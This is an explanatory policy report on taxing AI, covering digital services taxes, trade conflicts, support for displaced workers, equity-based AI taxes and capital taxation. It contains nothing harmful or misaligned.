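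His examples show that taxes are not the only factor in where companies locate, since California and London also have customers, skilled workers and good infrastructure, but they do not show that companies seek out higher taxes. His argument also concerns profit taxes, so it gives no reason to expect companies to keep robots in a country that charges a fee for each one. When South Korea cut its tax credit and firms there installed fewer robots, some of the robots they would have installed may have gone to Korean companies' factories abroad.

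### Users who switch models

Customers could avoid the tax without moving by switching to a provider that doesn't charge it. The best comparison may be American online shopping. When states began requiring Amazon to collect sales tax, households in those states cut their Amazon spending by about 9%, according to the economists Brian Baugh, Itzhak Ben-David and Hoonsuk Park. But a firm that has built its software around one model would find it harder to switch than an online shopper does.

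The design of the tax can make it easier to switch to untaxed AI. Many digital taxes apply only to companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million, so a similar AI tax would exempt small providers that resell access to open-weight models. A foreign company with no staff or bank account in Kenya could also ignore the tax, and Kenya would have few ways to make it pay. A firm can also do without a provider by running a downloadable model itself. A tax on the customer can in principle cover all these cases, but officials would depend on firms to report what they use.

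### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

Governments acting alone have already tried taxing foreign technology companies through digital services taxes. These taxes take a percentage of a large company's revenue from certain online activities, wherever the company is based. CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) compiles official figures on the revenue they raise. CCIA is a lobby group that represents companies paying the tax.

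| Country | Rate | Main activities taxed | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2% | Search engines, social media, marketplaces | $1.25 billion |
| France | 3% | Online platforms, targeted advertising | $875 million |
| Italy | 3% | Advertising, online platforms, user data | $720 million |
| Spain | 3% | Advertising, online platforms, user data | $463 million |
| Austria | 5% | Online advertising | $155 million |

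These taxes would generally not cover the furniture maker's contract, because the contract is for AI, not advertising or access to a marketplace. They might cover a free chatbot funded by adverts.

Successive American governments have objected that digital services taxes mainly hit American companies. In October 2021 the United States agreed to drop planned tariffs against five European countries while the OECD worked on a replacement for the taxes, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). The Tax Foundation reports that this agreement has lapsed. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax, Section 899, but removed it from the final tax law.

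On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies. According to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026), the tariff would take effect immediately and override existing trade deals. His legal power to impose it is doubtful. In February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law, and the 10% global tariff he announced in their place could last only 150 days. The usual alternative, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, requires an investigation of each country's practices.

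That route is slower but still a serious threat. In April Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told Congress that his office had drafted possible Section 301 actions and wanted "outcomes" from the EU, Australia and South Korea, The Korea Times reported. In July Trump announced an investigation of the EU over its fines on technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026).

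Some governments have given way to American pressure. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, reports that in 2025 Canada withdrew its 3% tax to keep trade talks going, Pakistan suspended a 5% tax, and India abolished its 6% levy on online advertising. France dropped a plan to double its rate to 6%. But the five taxes in the table remain in force, and Italy widened its tax in 2025. American pressure has therefore done more to prevent new taxes and increases than to remove the established European ones.

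Small countries have more to lose from American tariffs. The United States imports about $60 billion of goods from France each year and about $700 million from Kenya. A 1.5% tariff on French goods would collect as much as France's digital tax raises. If a Kenyan AI tax raised $2.4 million, a 0.35% tariff on Kenyan goods would match it. Irwin, Wu and Barez expect American opposition and suggest that groups of countries introduce token taxes together.

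The EU may soon test that idea. In November 2026 António Costa, who chairs meetings of EU leaders, included a digital tax in his plan for the 2028–2034 EU budget. The European branch of CCIA, a tech lobby group, urged leaders to reject it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*). After the leaders met, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the tax had "broad support" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*). Rudl (2026), in *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann*, attributes the change to Trump's political weakness and notes that Germany no longer seems to be blocking the plan.

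The draft would charge 3% to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide turnover and at least €50 million in digital sales in the EU, according to EconoTimes. Negotiators hope to discuss the law itself in 2027. An earlier EU proposal failed because every member state must agree to tax laws. Euronews reported in September that an EU-wide levy might raise up to €25 billion a year. At 3%, that would require more than €800 billion in taxed sales, so the estimate probably assumes a higher rate or a much wider range of services. The draft covers digital advertising, but the levy would apply to the furniture maker's contract only if AI subscriptions were also taxed.

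### Trade rules, treaties and American states

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have long agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads. In 2024 they extended the agreement until March 2026 at the latest. The United States wants a permanent ban, according to VATupdate. Such a ban would stop France from charging a duty on tokens as they arrived from Ireland, but not from taxing all AI use at the same rate, whoever supplied it. A tax that applied only to foreign providers could break WTO rules on trade in services if France had promised to treat foreign and domestic providers equally.

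Changing tax treaties would let customers' countries tax some of the profit. The OECD's Pillar One proposal would cover multinationals with more than €20 billion in revenue and profit margins above 10%. A quarter of the profit above that margin would become taxable where the customers are. For a qualifying provider with a 20% overall margin, $2,500 of profit would become taxable in France for every $100,000 of French sales, and France would collect about $625. The negotiations have stalled. The Tax Foundation cites a congressional staff estimate that the plan would have cost the US government $1.4 billion.

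Another option is Article 12B of the United Nations model tax treaty, which lets a customer's country tax payments for automated digital services, but only if both countries include it in their treaty with each other. Kenya could ask Ireland for such a clause, though Ireland would have little reason to agree. UN members also plan to finish negotiating a wider tax convention in 2027.

American states face similar problems with one another. Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, they have been able to require out-of-state sellers to collect sales tax, so Ohio can tax an Ohio firm's use of a Californian model running in Virginia. But the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act forbids states to tax online commerce more heavily than its offline equivalent, so a state tax on chatbots alone would invite a lawsuit. Maryland's tax on digital advertising has already faced several federal challenges, according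 to EconoFact. Chicago's lease tax is probably safer because it also covers office equipment.

### What other governments and the IMF favour

No large economy outside the United States seems to have adopted a tax on tokens or on AI as such. Pasquale Tridico, an Italian member of the European Parliament, called in 2024 for taxing AI across Europe but admitted he did not know how, according to Bloomberg Government. Poland has drafted a 3% digital services tax, and a Belgian bill proposes the same rate, according to TaxProf Blog (2026). Poland would deduct a company's corporate tax from its digital tax bill, so the tax would fall mainly on companies that pay little corporate tax there. Britain has kept its 2% digital services tax, which covers search engines but not paid access to an AI model.

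Several Asian governments are using tax breaks to compete for AI investment. South Korea added AI in 2025 to the technologies that qualify for its most generous tax credits. India abolished its digital levies and, in its February 2026 budget, offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers from Indian data centres. China taxes the profits of approved high-technology companies at 15% instead of the usual 25%.

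The International Monetary Fund (IMF) advised against special taxes on AI in a 2024 staff paper, *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, arguing that they would be hard to design and could slow productivity growth. It recommended taxing capital income more effectively and reviewing tax breaks that encourage firms to replace workers. A country such as Kenya could review its tax breaks without anyone else's agreement, but taxing capital income is harder when most of the profit from its citizens' AI use belongs to companies abroad.

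## Are there better ways to pay for the transition?

A government that followed the IMF's advice could help displaced workers without taxing AI itself. The amount it would have to raise depends on the kind of help it offered.

### What each kind of help costs

The table gives rough costs for one displaced worker and for a million. The unemployment benefit is assumed to be half of a $60,000 salary, paid for 26 weeks.

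| Help | Cost per person | Cost for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Training voucher | $2,500 | $2.5 billion |
| Wage insurance | $5,600 | $5.6 billion |
| Cash payment of $1,000 a month | $12,000 a year | $12 billion a year |
| Unemployment benefit | $15,000 | $15 billion |
| Public job | $60,000 a year | $60 billion a year |

A 3% tax on $300 billion of AI revenue would raise $9 billion, enough to fund vouchers and wage insurance for a million people but only 150,000 public jobs.

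Training is cheap and popular, but the evidence for it is mixed. The main US programme gives about 200,000 people a year a training voucher, at a total cost of about $500 million (Jacobs, *AI & the Retraining Challenge*). In a large randomised trial of its predecessor, intensive one-to-one help such as career counselling raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 over the follow-up period, but offering training as well did not raise them further (D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues, 2015, *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*). However, Wilson (2019), writing for the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for training, points out that the trial was not designed to judge vocational courses.

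Retraining may work better for workers in jobs exposed to AI. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared trainees with similar people who received only job search help. For workers from the most exposed occupations, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. A gain of $3,000 a quarter would be worth almost five times the average voucher even if it lasted only one year. The researchers attribute most of the gain to people moving into jobs that AI affects less.

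By contrast, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), which uses 23 million records from the same programme, finds that retraining rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field, and some of the wage gains may just be people recovering from a bad year. The two papers measure exposure differently. For example, a clerk who becomes a warehouse packer does work that is less exposed to chatbots but just as routine.

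Wage insurance has better evidence. Suppose a factory worker on $45,000 loses that job and finds another at $37,000. Under a US scheme for people who lost work to foreign trade, the government paid up to half of the $8,000 difference for up to two years. Only workers aged 50 or over qualified, so economists could compare them with slightly younger workers. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and earned $18,000 more over four years, according to NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). They also claimed less unemployment benefit and paid more tax, which together more than covered the scheme's cost.

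The effect on employment disappeared by the fourth year, since the insurance mainly helped people find work sooner. It would probably do less after mass layoffs, when everyone with a subsidy would be competing for the same few vacancies. It also pays nothing to people who never find another job.

Unemployment insurance benefits vary widely between states. Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, or $3,300, while Massachusetts pays for up to 30 weeks. Almost three quarters of the unemployed people who might have qualified in 2022 did not apply, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. New graduates and freelancers usually don't qualify, so it would miss many of the young people who cannot find a first office job. Mark Muro of Brookings has suggested a temporary "Universal Basic Adjustment Benefit" for displaced workers.

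A public job gives someone an income and useful work, such as looking after children, but it does less to help them get an ordinary job later. The economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes and found that public jobs had small or negative effects on later employment.

Cash payments cost far more if everyone gets them. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collects. In a trial led by the economist Eva Vivalt, people on low incomes who received that amount for three years worked one or two fewer hours a week than a comparison group. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that a basic income would help societies adjust well. He would rather subsidise work, including work that people find meaningful but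 aren't paid for today.

### Reserving the money for displaced workers

Most supporters of an AI tax want the law to reserve the money for workers. This earmarking seems to win votes, and the idea appeals to some politicians in both American parties. President Trump wants AI companies to give "something back to the public", according to *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (Michel, 2026).

The revenue may not match the need. If a tax raised $9 billion in a year when AI displaced 100,000 people, the fund would have $90,000 for each of them. If AI displaced a million people the next year and the tax raised the same amount, the fund would have $9,000 for each. Similarly, Alaska's oil fund pays every resident a dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, although Alaskans did not need three times as much help in 2022.

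A reserve fund could smooth these swings, but legislators could still offset the earmark by cutting other funding. If Congress put $500 million of token tax money into training vouchers and cut the vouchers' regular budget by the same amount, workers would gain nothing.

Limiting the money to people displaced by AI could also exclude many of them. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresianu (2026) of the Tax Foundation point to Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme that included the wage insurance. Few eligible workers used the programme, partly because it is hard to show that trade caused a particular layoff. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) also concludes that the programme failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. Bunn and Muresianu expect an AI fund to have the same trouble,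 since many firms that blame AI for layoffs were short of money or had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022.

A government could avoid this by earmarking the revenue without asking why people lost their jobs. For example, it could put AI tax revenue into unemployment insurance and raise benefits for everyone. Bunn and Muresianu also want to improve unemployment insurance, but without a special tax. Muresianu would weaken the link between an employer's past layoffs and its contributions, which is the opposite of what a layoff charge would do.

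### Who would bear the tax?

Customers bear more of a token tax than providers do if providers can adjust more easily to a change in price. Suppose customers buy 1% fewer tokens when the price rises by 1%, and providers supply 3% fewer when the price they keep falls by 1%. Customers then bear 3/(3+1), or three quarters, of a small tax. If the two responses were swapped, customers would bear a quarter.

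Customers can't avoid the tax by switching between taxed providers, but they can by switching to an untaxed substitute, such as an open-weight model, a foreign service or a human worker. Providers that have already built data centres cannot easily cut supply, so they would bear more of the tax at first. Over several years they could build less, and customers would bear more. Strong competition also shifts more of the tax to customers, as in the Kenyan example.

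A business customer can in turn pass the tax on to its own customers. Hotels in one city compete mostly with each other and would all pay the tax, so they could raise their prices. A factory that exports furniture competes with foreign firms that do not pay it, so it would have to accept lower profits, pay its staff less or make less furniture. The country's own firms would probably bear most of a robot tax at first, before passing any of it on, because few countries buy enough robots to push down the world price.

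Digital services taxes offer some evidence about who ends up paying when governments tax technology companies. When France introduced its 3% tax in 2019, Amazon raised the fees it charged French sellers by 3%. Google adds 2%, the rate of the British tax, to the bill for adverts shown in Britain. In both cases, the companies passed the charge to smaller businesses, which may have passed some of it on to shoppers.

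Workers can also bear part of a tax on profits. Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch studied 6,800 changes to local business tax rates in Germany and found that workers bore about half of the tax through lower wages. French firms likewise raised hourly pay after the government stopped taxing their equipment. Part of any tax on companies, even one meant to help workers, therefore seems likely to come out of wages.

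### Comparing the alternatives

The next table shows how large each tax would have to be to raise $60 billion a year, enough to pay for a million public jobs, if the tax didn't change anyone's behaviour. It assumes AI revenue of $300 billion a year, realised capital gains of $1.5 trillion and a consumption tax on half of all household spending. In fiscal 2025, federal corporate tax raised about $450 billion at a 21% rate.

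| Option | Size needed | Who probably bears it | When the money arrives | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | 20% of AI revenue | Mostly AI users | At once | New tax on few firms |
| Higher corporate tax | 3 points on the rate | Shareholders, some workers | When firms make profits | Existing returns |
| Higher capital gains tax | 4 points on the rate | Mostly wealthy investors | When they sell | Existing returns |
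| National consumption tax | About 0.6% | Everyone who spends | After a new system is in place | New tax on millions of firms |
| Public ownership | $1.2 trillion of shares, paying 5% a year | Existing shareholders | When the fund has cash | New fund |

In practice, each option would need a higher rate than this, especially the token tax, because a 20% price rise would drive many customers to untaxed models. The consumption tax needs the lowest rate because it would apply to so much spending. But a government would not create a new national tax just to charge 0.6%, so this option makes sense mainly as part of a larger reform, such as Muresianu's proposal to replace part of the income tax.

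**Corporate tax** applies to firms that use AI as well as firms that sell it. The company that replaced its office worker with software paid $9,400 more in corporate tax, whereas a 3% tax on the $20,000 of software would raise $600. But large companies can record profits in low-tax countries. Wamhoff and colleagues list several Senate bills that would tax those profits at home.

**Capital gains tax** could raise a lot from people who get rich from AI, but only when they sell their assets. If a founder's shares rise from almost nothing to $10 billion, the founder would owe about $2.4 billion in tax on selling them. If the founder keeps them until death, nobody ever pays income tax on that gain. Senator Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax would tax the richest people every year on the rise in value of their listed shares. For assets that are hard to value, such as shares in a private AI company,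 the tax would be due at sale, with an extra charge to make up for the delay.

**Ending expensing** would raise a lot of money at first and then very little. If companies bought $500 billion of servers in a year and could deduct only 20% at first, they would pay up to $84 billion more tax that year. They would get nearly all of that back over the next five years as they claimed the remaining deductions. At 5% interest, the government's lasting gain would be about $8.6 billion. Its annual revenue would stay higher than before only while companies kept buying more servers each year. Wamhoff and colleagues would also limit deductions for interest, which would remove much of the advantage of borrowing to buy machines.

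Corporate tax on income from equipment is already roughly a **tax on economic rent**, because firms can deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, which is called expensing. Muresianu would extend expensing to all investment. A government could then raise the corporate rate with less harm, since an investment that earned 5% before tax would still earn 5% after tax, whether the rate was 21% or 35%. A higher rate would still do some harm, because a firm choosing between two countries will look at the rate on its largest profits.

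**A windfall tax** has the same aim but would apply only to unusually large profits. Officials would have to decide what counts as unusual, and Gordon and Patel warn that substantial revenue may be years away. Land is another source of rent, and its owners can't move it abroad. But land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, which limits how much a tax on them could raise.

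Existing taxes would also bring in more money if AI sped up growth. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026), from the Budget Lab at Yale, projects enough extra revenue in 2030 to pay for up to 3.6 million public jobs. Congress would have to choose to spend it on displaced workers, and Bunn and Muresianu note that the money is also needed to reduce the deficit.

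Research groups that rarely agree prefer general taxes to special ones on AI. The Tax Foundation argues that better technology has let governments tax more broadly. Early American governments relied on tariffs and excises because ports and distilleries were easy to watch, and only later could they tax everyone's income. On this view, a token tax would be a step back toward narrow taxes. Gordon and Patel worry about "fiscal illusion", in which a narrow AI tax makes politicians think they have fixed the budget. ITEP treats reform of income and corporate taxes as the minimum and says defining AI would be a major challenge for any tax on it.

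ITEP and the Tax Foundation disagree about expensing. ITEP wants investors to pay more tax, while the Tax Foundation would tax consumption. Gordon and Patel favour taxing capital income, but note that many economists prefer a consumption tax.

### Taking the tax in shares

A government could also tax AI companies in shares instead of money. Two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, have developed an equity tax that a company would pay in its own stock. According to Coy's *Everyone Wants to Tax A.I. The Big Disagreement*, Senator Bernie Sanders took up the idea after reading about it.

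Sanders published his U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in June 2026. It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, or advanced robotics. Each would have to give the Treasury half of the company in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. It would lose no cash, but its existing owners would then hold only half of the company. If it later issued 10 million more shares, for example to pay staff, the government would get another 10 million.

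This design avoids some problems of other taxes. Nobody has to value the company to calculate half of its shares, and the company can pay even if it makes a loss. The public would also share in any later growth. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI business, normally within 90 days, as Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

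Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion. The bill would let Congress pay out 5% of its value each year, or about $1,000 per American. If share prices fell by a quarter, the payment would drop to $750.

Finding the cash may be harder. Young AI companies generally pay no dividends, and large technology companies pay small ones. If the fund earned dividends of 1%, it would receive $70 billion a year, but the payments would cost $350 billion. Under the bill, no payment can require the fund to sell shares, so the Treasury might have to borrow the rest.

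The tax would also discourage new companies. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of a start-up that should eventually be worth $2 billion. The stake would grow to $200 million without the tax, but once the company passed the $200 million threshold, the tax would reduce the stake to $100 million and the investor would have gained nothing. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, and each company would pay it only once, but every company that reached the threshold later would owe it as well.

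A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and appoint directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition and the environment, even at the expense of profit, but Americans would receive larger payments if the shares rose. Coy asks how fund managers should vote when the public and investors want different things. Bearer-Friend and Polcz have argued that ownership would both give the public a say and align the Treasury with investors. In the TIME article *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) call a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI.

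Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that the government cannot neutrally regulate companies it partly owns. He adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil that their governments owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Supporters reply that AI companies built their models on the public's writing, art and research.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It would invest in AI companies and in companies that use AI. Including the latter makes sense because competition could push token prices so low that most of the profit went to AI's customers. But if the government bought the fund's shares, taxpayers or lenders would have to pay first. Anthropic has also proposed a sovereign wealth fund.

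### Should governments tax capital in general?

The debate over public ownership is part of a larger one about whether taxing the owners of machines helps workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that under full automation, taxing those owners would be almost the only way to stop extreme inequality.

They argue that the need for workers limits how fast owners can get richer today. A furniture factory with ten workers has little use for a hundredth sanding machine, so each extra machine earns less, while the workers who run them become more valuable. If robots could run themselves, the hundredth would still be useful and its owner's income would keep growing. Rich people also save more and get better returns, so they would own a growing share of the economy. Trammell and his co-author therefore want a worldwide tax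 on capital that rises with wealth, and especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They accept that the capital tax would slow growth, and that capital would quickly leave any country that imposed the tax on its own.

Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax, a 20% tax on the return means a machine has to earn 5% before tax, so nobody builds one that would earn 4.5%. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. Because some machines are never built, workers lose more than the government collects, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving to another country, but savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

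Albrecht thinks his opponents contradict themselves, because they expect robots that multiply quickly and can operate anywhere, which would make it easiest for owners to escape a tax. He also doubts that wages will shrink to nothing. New AI chips make old ones obsolete so fast that chips might lose 30% of their value a year. If savers also want a 3% return, machines have to earn 33% a year however many there are, or investment will stop growing before labour's share of income reaches zero.

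His result depends on machines raising wages overall, which people who worry about so-so automation dispute. It also describes the long run, after savers have had time to adjust. The German finding that workers bear about half of a local business tax suggests that owners cannot avoid the tax entirely.

The two sides are closer on what to do if human labour becomes worthless. A tax on capital could then no longer hurt workers by lowering their wages, and Albrecht points out that governments could still tax consumption or land. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and his co-author agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared out equally, would not discourage saving in such an economy. They still want to tax capital because a consumption tax would let a few people end up owning nearly everything, even if everyone else had enough to live on. The remaining disagreement is partly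 about whether great wealth is harmful in itself. Weinzierl adds that taxing capital owners can make people more willing to accept the economic system as fair, and thinks this could be worth more than the lost investment.

### The best case for a token tax

A token tax would raise money before AI companies make profits. Under American law, a company can use past losses to cancel up to 80% of a later year's taxable profit. If an AI provider lost $20 billion and then made a profit of $10 billion in a year, it would pay the 21% corporate tax on only $2 billion, which comes to $420 million. If its revenue that year was $100 billion, a 3% token tax would raise $3 billion, and the tax would also have raised money in the years when the company was losing money.

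Casar argues that if the tax covered business use, its revenue would also rise as firms used more AI to replace staff. Corporate tax revenue may not rise, for example when a firm that automates is losing money or passes its savings to customers through lower prices.

But the customers who replace workers are often profitable, and the office worker example shows that their corporate tax can raise much more. The federal government can also borrow until the profits arrive. Borrowing $60 billion at 4% to fund a year of public jobs would cost $2.4 billion a year in interest, far less than a 20% tax would cost everyone who uses AI.

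Early revenue matters most to a government that cannot borrow. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger, accepts Albrecht's point that a compute tax would be inefficient, but supports one as an emergency measure for a government whose better taxes already raise nearly all they can and whose debt is about to get out of control. The United States is not in that position, since it has no national consumption tax and collects far less from labour than it could. American states are closer to it, because nearly all of them have to balance their budgets and they share the cost of unemployment benefits. A state facing sudden layoffs could not wait for AI companies to become profitable, but it could immediately collect a general tax on rented computing, like Chicago's.
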